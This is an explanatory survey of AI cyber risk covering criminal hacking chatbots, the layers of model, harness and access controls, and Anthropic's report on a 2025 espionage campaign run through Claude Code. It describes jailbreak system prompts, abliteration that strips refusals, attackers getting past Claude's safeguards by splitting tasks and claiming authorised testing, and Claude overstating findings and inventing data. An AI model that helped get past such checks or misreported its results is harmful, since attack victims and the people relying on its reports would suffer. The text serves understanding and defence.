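# General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built hacking models in the public debate about AI cyber risk

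## Models, chatbots, agents and hacking tools: what each word refers to

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software can also find mistakes in it, including some that let an outsider break into a computer. The companies behind the best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), test their systems for hacking ability and restrict what the public can do with them. They let approved security professionals do more, and OpenAI also trains separate versions of its models for security work. Since 2023, criminals have sold chatbots that they advertise as hacking tools.

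Press reports and official statements often use "chatbot", "AI model" and "hacking AI" interchangeably for models, chatbots, agents and hacking tools. At other times they treat a chatbot and a hacking model as different kinds of thing although both contain the same software. Telling them apart requires terms from both computer security and AI.

### Terms from computer security

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that somebody may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. For example, an office program might let staff download reports by typing a file name, but fail to check the names. Anyone who typed the right name could then fetch other files, such as a list of passwords. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is whatever takes advantage of it, in this case a request that returns the password list. Brooklyn College's *Information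 Security*, a page of course definitions, describes an exploit as a tool, such as a piece of software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Many flaws are useless to an attacker, so a working exploit is the usual proof that a flaw matters.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and that has no fix. NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Once the maker releases a fix, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but machines without the fix remain vulnerable.

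Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find. The testers use the same methods as criminals, so hacking skill is dual use, meaning it serves both attack and defence. Anthropic, in its account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, counts breaking in and developing exploits as part of a tester's daily work. It distinguishes legitimate work from harmful work by who does it and under what authority. A chatbot has little information about either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer about to repair the code or from someone looking for a way to attack it.

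Most of the figures in the debate come from two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a person or an AI must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that such exercises test single skills in isolation. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing whether someone can complete a whole attack. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes it has shown that it can take over a weakly defended network once inside, but has not shown that it can break into a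 bank.

### The layers of a deployed system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A chatbot in this sense is a product, and the model inside it can also be used in other products.

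The model itself consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text and code, then refine it for particular uses. In learning how programs work, a model also learns a good deal about how they fail, even if its developers did not intend to build a hacking tool. The weights therefore hold most of a system's knowledge about attacks, and that knowledge grows as models improve in general. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security-testing company Irregular, compares two of OpenAI's general-purpose models on 226 hacking challenges built on real systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

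Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as helping to steal passwords. It also alters the weights, but it mainly changes how the model responds to requests, and much of the underlying knowledge stays in place. This makes jailbreaks possible, because an unusual prompt can get past the refusal and bring the knowledge out.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 allow some searches for software vulnerabilities, block automated exploit development, and also block some harmless requests. A classifier restricts what users can get from the model but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still answer blocked requests if the classifier is turned off.

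*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as everything the model needs but does not itself supply. A model on its own produces only text. If that text is a command, the harness runs it on a computer, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle for minutes or days. A model working this way is an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming, and people use both for security work. Chatbots now come with tools too, which has blurred the line between chatbot and agent, so the important differences are which tools the model can use and for how long.

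A harness can change results a great deal. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses on the same 33 capture-the-flag tasks. It solved 15 in Claude Code, 15 in Codex and only 7 in a harness called CAI. The comparison is imperfect because CAI stopped each attempt at 10 dollars or 100 turns, and because most of the team work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), an independent study of general assistant tasks, also found a large effect, with the choice of harness changing a single model's score by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, but the results contradicted this.

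The harness can also restrict what a model does. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for penetration-testing research, points out that every action passes through the harness. The harness can therefore log each command and block some of them.

Access terms determine who may use which version of a model, and with which safeguards. Under vetted access, a company relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's scheme, originally named Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak's Blue tier covers defensive work, while its Red tier covers penetration testing and exploit development and is normally open only to organisations. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Individuals can join the lowest after an identity check, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest with the US government.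 All three tiers prohibit extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

Approval changes a model's safeguards but not its training. OpenAI says that Daybreak access does not turn GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, into a cyber-specialised one. Safeguards can also be tighter for particular users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a stricter setting for people the company has flagged as high risk, so two customers can type the same words and get different answers.

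The last element is the person using the tool. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of a test network. They paired the participants by experience and let one of each pair use AI. Thirteen of the 20 with AI got from the network's outer zone into its internal part, compared with three of the 20 without. Human skill still mattered, as the best individual score went to someone working without AI. Working alone for the same time, the same AI found 22 flaws, well above the average for either group, but never reached an internal machine. That was a single run of a mid-priced set-up, and stronger models need less help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.

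A product can run a model that its name doesn't identify. The participants in that experiment used Claude Code, but the model inside it was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a Chinese company. Yu and colleagues chose the combination partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing with refusals.

### Training, ability and permission

The phrase "hacking AI" conflates whether the maker trained the model for security work, whether the model is good at that work, and whether the system will do it for a particular user. These three things vary independently. In the table, "no" under training means the maker does not present the model as a security model.

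| System and user | Trained for security work? | Good at it? | Will it build an exploit for this user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary customer | No | Yes: 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's test | Generally no; OpenAI offers it for code review and repair |
| GPT-6 Astra, organisation with Daybreak Red | No | Yes: the same model | Yes, for systems the organisation may test |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, approved organisation | Yes, mainly to refuse less | Roughly as good as GPT-5.5 | Yes, for systems the organisation may test |
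| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code, participants in the study by Yu and colleagues | No | In part: many flaws found, no internal access alone | Yes, with few refusals |

A company can give a model extra security training to raise its skill, lower its refusals, or both, and "cyber model" can refer to any of these. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) calls GPT-5.5-Cyber "cyber-permissive" and states that the company did not intend the first version to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. A general-purpose model that is more capable than a cyber model can therefore be more dangerous if its safeguards fail.

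### One request in four set-ups

Suppose that the owner of the office program asks an AI to find the flaw in it and show that it matters.

The owner pastes the code into a public chatbot. A current model will probably notice the missing check, explain it and write the repair, all of which is ordinary code review. Showing that the flaw matters requires an exploit, and asking for one may trigger the chatbot's safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a comparable case in which a user asked for a working exploit against a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Under default access, the user got either a warning that the chat had been flagged or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs the affected version.

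When the owner runs the same model as an agent, it can read the whole program instead of a pasted fragment, start a copy on a test machine, and send that copy odd file names to see how it responds. The agent can then test its guesses about a flaw and discard the wrong ones without the owner's help. The tools do not remove any safeguards by themselves. In Codex, OpenAI's standard safeguards apply unless an approved user has switched Daybreak on, so the agent may find the flaw and still decline to write the exploit.

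In OpenAI's React example, the same GPT-5.5 with vetted access fulfilled the request for proof by writing a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit, then running the exploit against the server. When the user asked it to try the exploit on a live website, it declined and suggested defensive checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out that request too and broke into a test service. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise its tiers, and they do not measure how often each version behaves this way.

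An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives its owner control of every layer. No company can screen requests with a classifier or suspend the user's account. The model may have been trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can train that away. The IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace with such models. The owner may still have good reasons to use one, because the code and any flaw found in it stay on the owner's systems. How well the model performs depends on its weights and the harness. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm AISLE that small open-weight models in well-built harnesses can match the leading models on some attack tasks.

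### Two opposite errors

One error is to mistake a restricted or specially configured system for the public chatbot, and published test scores make this easy to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for the model on a test of exploit-building, and adds in a single line that its Astra results reflect vetted access, not the default configuration. Digital Watch reports a similar warning from the AI Security Institute that its own figures do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. Someone who misses such a line will assume that every ChatGPT subscriber has abilities that OpenAI had opened only to approved users.

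A chatbot that nobody built for hacking may still be able to hack. In June 2026 the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) ran over an article whose first sentence described a model that would be blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The model, Fable 5, did have those capabilities. Anthropic had announced it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which it was giving to a small group of defenders with some safeguards lifted. People who test systems for a living seem to know that general-purpose tools can hack. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 159 people who had used AI in penetration testing during the previous year, and found that 54% relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, while 21% relied mainly on agents made for penetration testing.

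## WormGPT and other hacking chatbots sold to criminals

In March 2023 a user of Hack Forums, a website where people trade hacking tools, announced a chatbot that would answer any request. It went on sale in June as WormGPT, for 60 to 100 euros a month or about 5,000 euros for a private installation. Simonovich (2025) traces its history in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, for the network-security company Cato Networks. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. The seller said he had trained it further on malware, exploit write-ups and templates for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, but he kept that data confidential, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

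FraudGPT followed in July at about 90 euros a month, and its advertisements promised phishing emails, malicious code and hacking lessons. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs named WormGPT's seller. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

In *Malla*, a study of AI services sold for crime, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) report paying for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third product without ever receiving access. Other customers made the same complaint on the forums. The researchers also traced 84 payments, worth 28,325 dollars, to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The last arrived on 12 September, five weeks after the announced closure. Security researchers managed to test WormGPT, so it did exist, but it was a small business.

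Much of the coverage repeated the sellers' description. An early IBM article introduced WormGPT as one of a range of tools "designed specifically for malicious cyberattacks". *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a scholarly survey, still contrasted WormGPT with general-purpose models, although it was reportedly built on one, GPT-J.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a farewell post by people who presented themselves as the developers of a much-reported crime chatbot. The study withholds the product's name and alters the wording of posts to protect forum users. The post said that they had built an unrestricted ChatGPT on GPT-J, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT itself. Its writers wanted less attention, so they had reason to play the product down. But investigators who have since examined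 how similar products work have mostly found little new in them either.

### Wrapping a commercial model

A seller can make an unrestricted chatbot by adding an instruction to a commercial model, by using an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or by training a model further for crime. Investigators have often found the first two methods, but they have rarely been able to confirm that a seller did any extra training.

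To wrap a commercial model, the seller rents access to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The seller's website forwards each customer's message to the AI company's model along with a system prompt, a standing instruction that gives the model a criminal persona and contains a jailbreak. The model's weights are unchanged, so the customer gets an ordinary model's skill with some of its refusals suppressed.

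Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums to measure how widespread malicious chatbot services were in 2023, and identified 14. They also collected 198 free chatbots with malicious uses from Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a chatbot made from an existing model and a custom instruction. Across all 212, they identified eight underlying models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and recovered 182 jailbreak prompts.

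Prompting an existing model was the most common method, though the free chatbots account for much of that result because Poe and FlowGPT offer custom instructions. The paid services varied more in their methods. BadGPT, at 120 dollars a month, and XXXGPT, at 90, both ran on GPT-3.5, while FreedomGPT used an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Sellers who rent a model depend on its owner. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024.

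By then anyone could sell a chatbot under the name "WormGPT". Simonovich got access to two later products of that name, both advertised on the forum BreachForums, and used jailbreaks to extract their instructions. A seller called keanu had advertised one of them in February 2025, and its responses identified it as Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Simonovich concluded that the product sent customers' messages to Grok with a jailbreak in the system prompt.

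The other, from a seller called xzin0vich, had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Its leaked instructions included an order not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, which suggests it was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Chatbots often misidentify themselves, so the leaked instructions are better evidence than the products' own descriptions of their origins. Simonovich thought the seller had probably trained the model further on illicit data, but did not demonstrate this. Simonovich also judged that neither product was a purpose-built model. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, likewise classified them as hijacked mainstream models.

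Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that the developer of a product named Xanthorox claimed to have built his own models and to run them on his own servers, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. SC Media cautioned that this might not be true, since the researchers it interviewed had seen only screenshots and the developer's videos. Google later found that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models. Tom's Hardware reported that these included Google's own Gemini, which the developer had connected to several free open-source tools so that it could work as an agent. His own work was therefore more in assembling this harness than in the model.

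A more recent case rests on firmer evidence because investigators could read the product's code. Kriminal.ai sells subscriptions to cybercriminals through an ordinary website listed in Google search. In August 2026, the security firm ThreatDown found that Kriminal resells answers it buys from AI companies and runs no model of its own. The code indicated that xAI supplied the default model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when asked. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes the product as rented computing behind a storefront. The product also breaches xAI's terms, which prohibit jailbreaking and resale, according to SiliconANGLE.

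Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* similarly reports that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around sellers of jailbroken access to commercial platforms, though these sellers repeatedly claimed to offer independent models.

### Removing refusals from an open-weight model

Users don't need to jailbreak an open-weight model if someone has already removed its refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe several ways of doing this. A developer can train the model on a set of examples with every refusal deleted, until it answers everything. A newer method, abliteration, requires no training. Researchers have found that refusals depend on a pattern of activity inside a model, and abliteration suppresses that pattern.

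The researchers mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and classified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each.

These figures overstate the criminal market, because the researchers counted any model without proper safeguards. The most popular was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with over 19 million downloads that its maker released without moderation. Erotic role-play was also one of the main uses. The researchers found only 32 listings connected with uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced forum users were teaching newcomers to build free substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, which leaves sellers with little to charge for.

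CyberScoop, reporting on Cato's findings, described WormGPT-style products as usually "cobbled together" from open-source models and other tools, and the two that Simonovich examined as simpler than most. This description is hard to reconcile with Trend Micro's account of a market built on commercial platforms. Nobody has a complete list of these products, and many sellers hide what they run.

### Training a model for crime

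People who sell hacking chatbots to criminals often claim that they have improved a model's hacking skill with extra training, as well as removing its refusals. There is little evidence that the training has improved these products. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, an early study of the subject from 2024, predicted that such training would help general-purpose models with tasks like finding vulnerabilities.

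Unit 42's report from late 2025 calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT "purpose-built" malicious models. But it also notes that the makers of WormGPT 4 would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained a model, and might simply be using a jailbreak. KawaiiGPT's creator says it is custom-built, to which Unit 42 adds "whether true or not". The creator's progress report on Telegram mentions Grok and Claude, so KawaiiGPT may be a wrapper too. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* left out these doubts and reported that both chatbots had been found to be designed exclusively for cybercrime.

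The products' output also does not show whether they were specially trained. WormGPT 4, which cost 50 dollars a month or 220 for life, wrote Unit 42 a working script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT, which is free, wrote a phishing email and short programs for stealing files and for moving between machines. Unit 42 called much of this code rudimentary, but argued that it still enables attacks by people who could not have written it. Such code is not evidence of special training, since Lin and colleagues had already found in 2023 that EscapeGPT, whose network traffic pointed to a jailbroken GPT-3.5, could write malicious code that ran and escaped detection by virus scanners.

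### What people on criminal forums use

Advertisements show what sellers offer, but not whether anyone finds it useful. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of use in 97,895 AI-related threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed about 3,200 threads in detail, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers found much curiosity about crime chatbots but very little use of them. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. People who had tried the products often reported that they could not produce usable code without expert guidance. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with them or built working tools. Despite its fame, WormGPT never featured in more than about 25 threads at a time.

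From early 2024, interest shifted to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. That became harder, and by the end of the year a new jailbreak usually lasted a few days or a week. Some forum members moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found these models slower and much less capable, and expensive to run. The people who got the most from AI could already program, and they mainly used mainstream chatbots to write ordinary code, often in legitimate jobs.

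The researchers later extended the data to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. In the first half of 2026, many forum members adopted Claude, again mostly for general programming, and more scammers offered fake access to it. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. The researchers' advice to policymakers was "don't panic".

Hughes and colleagues draw their evidence from forums that anyone can join, so it reveals little about organised gangs that talk in private. Successful users may also keep quiet. The researchers reply that real success would have produced a trade in guides and add-on tools, and they saw none. This inference is reasonable for the amateurs and small-time fraudsters who fill these forums, but weaker for professionals.

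New AI crime tools kept appearing in 2026, but that doesn't mean that any of them was widely used. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge in such tools on the dark web, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. In August, Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, described one that, according to Paubox, cost from 8 dollars a month, with 50 free questions. In September, Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reported on Luciferus, which the security company Sophos had found on sale. The low prices suggest that sellers have nothing scarce to offer.

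Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals had adopted AI for routine work such as drafting phishing messages, but had been slower than expected to adopt autonomous hacking. Many want the mainstream products, and some steal access to them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data stolen by malware from 5,871 computers and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of working login tokens for large technology and AI companies. A thief can use such a token to access a mainstream chatbot at someone else's expense, although the chatbot's safeguards still apply.

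### The case for taking unrestricted models seriously

WormGPT's weakness is a poor guide to what an unrestricted model could do today, because GPT-J was small and already two years old when WormGPT went on sale. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and AISLE's finding suggests that even small ones can now be useful to an attacker. Someone who downloads a capable model without refusals has a serious tool and does not need to subscribe to a criminal product. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them uncensored, unfiltered or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in one 30-day period, though download counts do not show who the users were or what they wanted.

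Cisco Talos, a security research group, also watched one attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. More often, the attackers it studied did not need to switch, because the model complied once they said they had permission. Hughes and colleagues are more positive about safeguards, which they credit with making jailbreaks scarce and short-lived on the forums. But they also accept that safeguards cannot stop a determined attacker, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

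The best-documented example is The Gentlemen, a group that attacks organisations with ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. In May 2026 someone leaked the group's internal chat, and Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analysed 3,366 messages. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* counts 483 victims in 66 countries in under a year. It quotes a report that attributes the group's growth partly to "a few open-weight models with the safety filters removed", and also to generous payments to partners, a supply of stolen logins and a rival's leaked methods.

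The models' contribution is less certain. According to VPN Central's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group Uses Fortinet Exploits, AI Tools, and Custom C2*, the leaked messages mention GPT and Claude for writing to victims, and uncensored models for sorting through stolen data. Sorting stolen files is valuable to an extortionist, and a group that runs its own model can do it without an AI company seeing the files. But the members were discussing the idea, and Sophos found it unclear from the same leak exactly how they used AI. KELA, a company that monitors cybercrime, found that the group relied on known software flaws and badly configured servers to break in.

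## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a hacking group had used Claude Code, the programming agent the company sells to software developers, to attack about 30 organisations. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools and claimed that the work was authorised testing. It did not need a special hacking model or a criminal chatbot like WormGPT. Many news reports said that a chatbot had carried out the attack, while some security researchers doubted that the AI had done as much as Anthropic claimed.

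### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It confirmed a handful of break-ins.

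An operator started each attack by entering a target. The group's own software then split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to be running defensive tests for real security companies. This got past Claude's refusal training long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

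Anthropic gives two examples of how the operators and the AI divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what the group would take.

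Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. In a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. They decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. The summary originally said that the AI made thousands of requests per second at its peak. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

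The 80–90% figure is easy to misread. The full report applies it to tactical operations, but the summary applies it to "the campaign", which sounds like everything the group did. People also did the large job of building the software that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the "hardest part of this entire system" in an interview quoted by Lawfare. He thought once the software existed, one person could do work that would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

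Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes invented data. It reported some passwords that did not work and presented some public information as discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The system the attackers built

The campaign combined a general-purpose model with two layers of harness. The inner layer was Claude Code, and the outer layer was the group's own software, which controlled when the campaign moved from one stage to the next, tracked progress and combined results from many sessions. Anthropic's report does not specify which version of Claude the group used.

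Most of the tools were open-source programs that penetration testers already use, including network scanners and password crackers. The group focused on connecting these tools to Claude and relied little on malware of its own.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study for Anthropic, describes how the system worked inside a victim's network. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the internal network, collected login keys there, and used them to move between machines. It adapted when it met systems the operators had not anticipated. It also prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal, and a human directed the final download.

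The study also compares GTG-1002 with other accounts in a set of 832 that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. The median account used 16, but several that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to how its software linked the techniques into one continuous attack.

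Anthropic designed this score and awards points for using agentic coding tools, so the 100 is not independent evidence that the harness was important. The count of techniques is more informative, because it shows that the group gave Claude an ordinary range of tasks. The group's use of Claude inside a victim's network was more unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move from one machine to another, while 560 used one to develop malware.

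### How the press described it

The CBS News headline *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* was typical of the early coverage. The article called Claude a "popular chatbot", never mentioned Claude Code, and quoted a speed of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later withdrew. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise told clients in a memo, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, that the attackers had tricked "Anthropic's chatbot Claude".

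The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* used the word "chatbot" throughout, beneath a photograph of the Claude app on a phone. It also said the hackers had built an attack program using Claude's coding assistance. This suggests that Claude helped write the program, which then carried out the attack. In Anthropic's account, the program ran Claude Code, and Claude Code carried out most of the attack.

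Claude Code ran commands, read the results and decided what to do next on its own, for hours at a time and against several targets at once. A reader of these reports would probably imagine someone asking for advice in a chat window, who would have to run every command and copy the result back by hand. The word "chatbot" also doesn't convey that the operators had the skill to build the outer harness and to recognise when Claude's results were false.

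But "chatbot" does convey that the attackers used a commercial product, which a headline about a "hacking AI" would have hidden. They did not steal the model or obtain a restricted version of it, and Anthropic's safeguards were on. At a congressional hearing on 17 December, Logan Graham of Anthropic said the attackers had neither hacked the company nor compromised the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

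The interface is also a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied involved misuse of Claude Code, but people who used only the chat interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The study shows that some chat-only users are serious attackers, but it does not show that a chat window is as useful as an agent for breaking into a network, because it included only accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

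Other reports identified the product correctly but overstated how independently it acted. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) named Claude Code, but said that Anthropic had found the first documented "fully automated cyberattack". Anthropic had written that the attack was largely automated, with people approving the main steps. The Axios article also quoted Senator Chris Murphy's warning that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority immediately.

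Some descriptions from Congress were less alarming. In *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a description that fits Anthropic's evidence better than "chatbot" or "fully automated". CyberScoop also emphasized the human role in its headline, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

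### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers complained that they could not check the report. Companies that describe an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their systems. Anthropic published none and did not name the open-source tools. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who listed what was missing and concluded that the paper "smells like bullshit". Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence.

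Anthropic also did not explain how it had linked the group to China, and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group it believed was using AI. Volexity supplied indicators and gave reasons for its belief, including the group's fast pace and nonsensical decisions.

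Some critics thought Anthropic had a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. LeCun thought Anthropic wanted regulation that would eliminate open-source models, which Meta published. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Such a motive would be a reason to want outside evidence, though it would not make the report false. The missing indicators made that evidence hard to get.

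Others accepted that the attack had happened but questioned how autonomous it was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes it as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thinks existing software and scripts could have been similarly efficient. In *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture*, rysiek (2026) argues more bluntly that a short script can also do most of the steps in an attack, send several requests a second and stop to ask its user a few questions, and nobody would say that the script had orchestrated the attack.

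This argument weakens Anthropic's use of speed as evidence. The full report says that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model", but speed alone cannot distinguish a model from a script. The better evidence is that Claude reportedly examined unfamiliar systems, chose what to try next and sorted stolen files by their value to a spy, which a simple script cannot do. However, Anthropic owns the logs that would show how often and how well Claude did this.

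Defenders of the report generally concede that the techniques were ordinary. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary", but that it was new for an AI to largely coordinate them. Lawfare considered the use of open-source tools exactly what one would expect. Seun Ajao, of Manchester Metropolitan University, suspected exaggeration but found several details credible, including the model's invented results and the small number of successful break-ins. A company trying only to advertise its model would have had little reason to publish either detail.

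Anthropic has since answered some of the complaints. The study by Guru and colleagues maps the group's methods onto the standard catalogue of attack techniques; the lack of such a mapping was one of djnn's complaints. In another report, from September 2026, the company names malicious programs used by a different group, includes indicators of compromise, and cites a Microsoft report on the same method of attack. The estimate of 80–90% still depends on Anthropic's own analysis.

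### Later attacks with general-purpose models

That September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are on general sale. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic writes that most of the operations went beyond "simple questions and responses from a chatbot", and that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

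Anthropic links one Russian espionage group to Midnight Blizzard, a name security researchers use for hackers working for the Russian state. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the software for a drone's vision system. It used Claude to build malicious programs and to monitor whether security products detected them. When a product detected one, AI agents modified the program and retested it until it went unnoticed. The human operator intervened mostly to adjust Claude Code's instructions.

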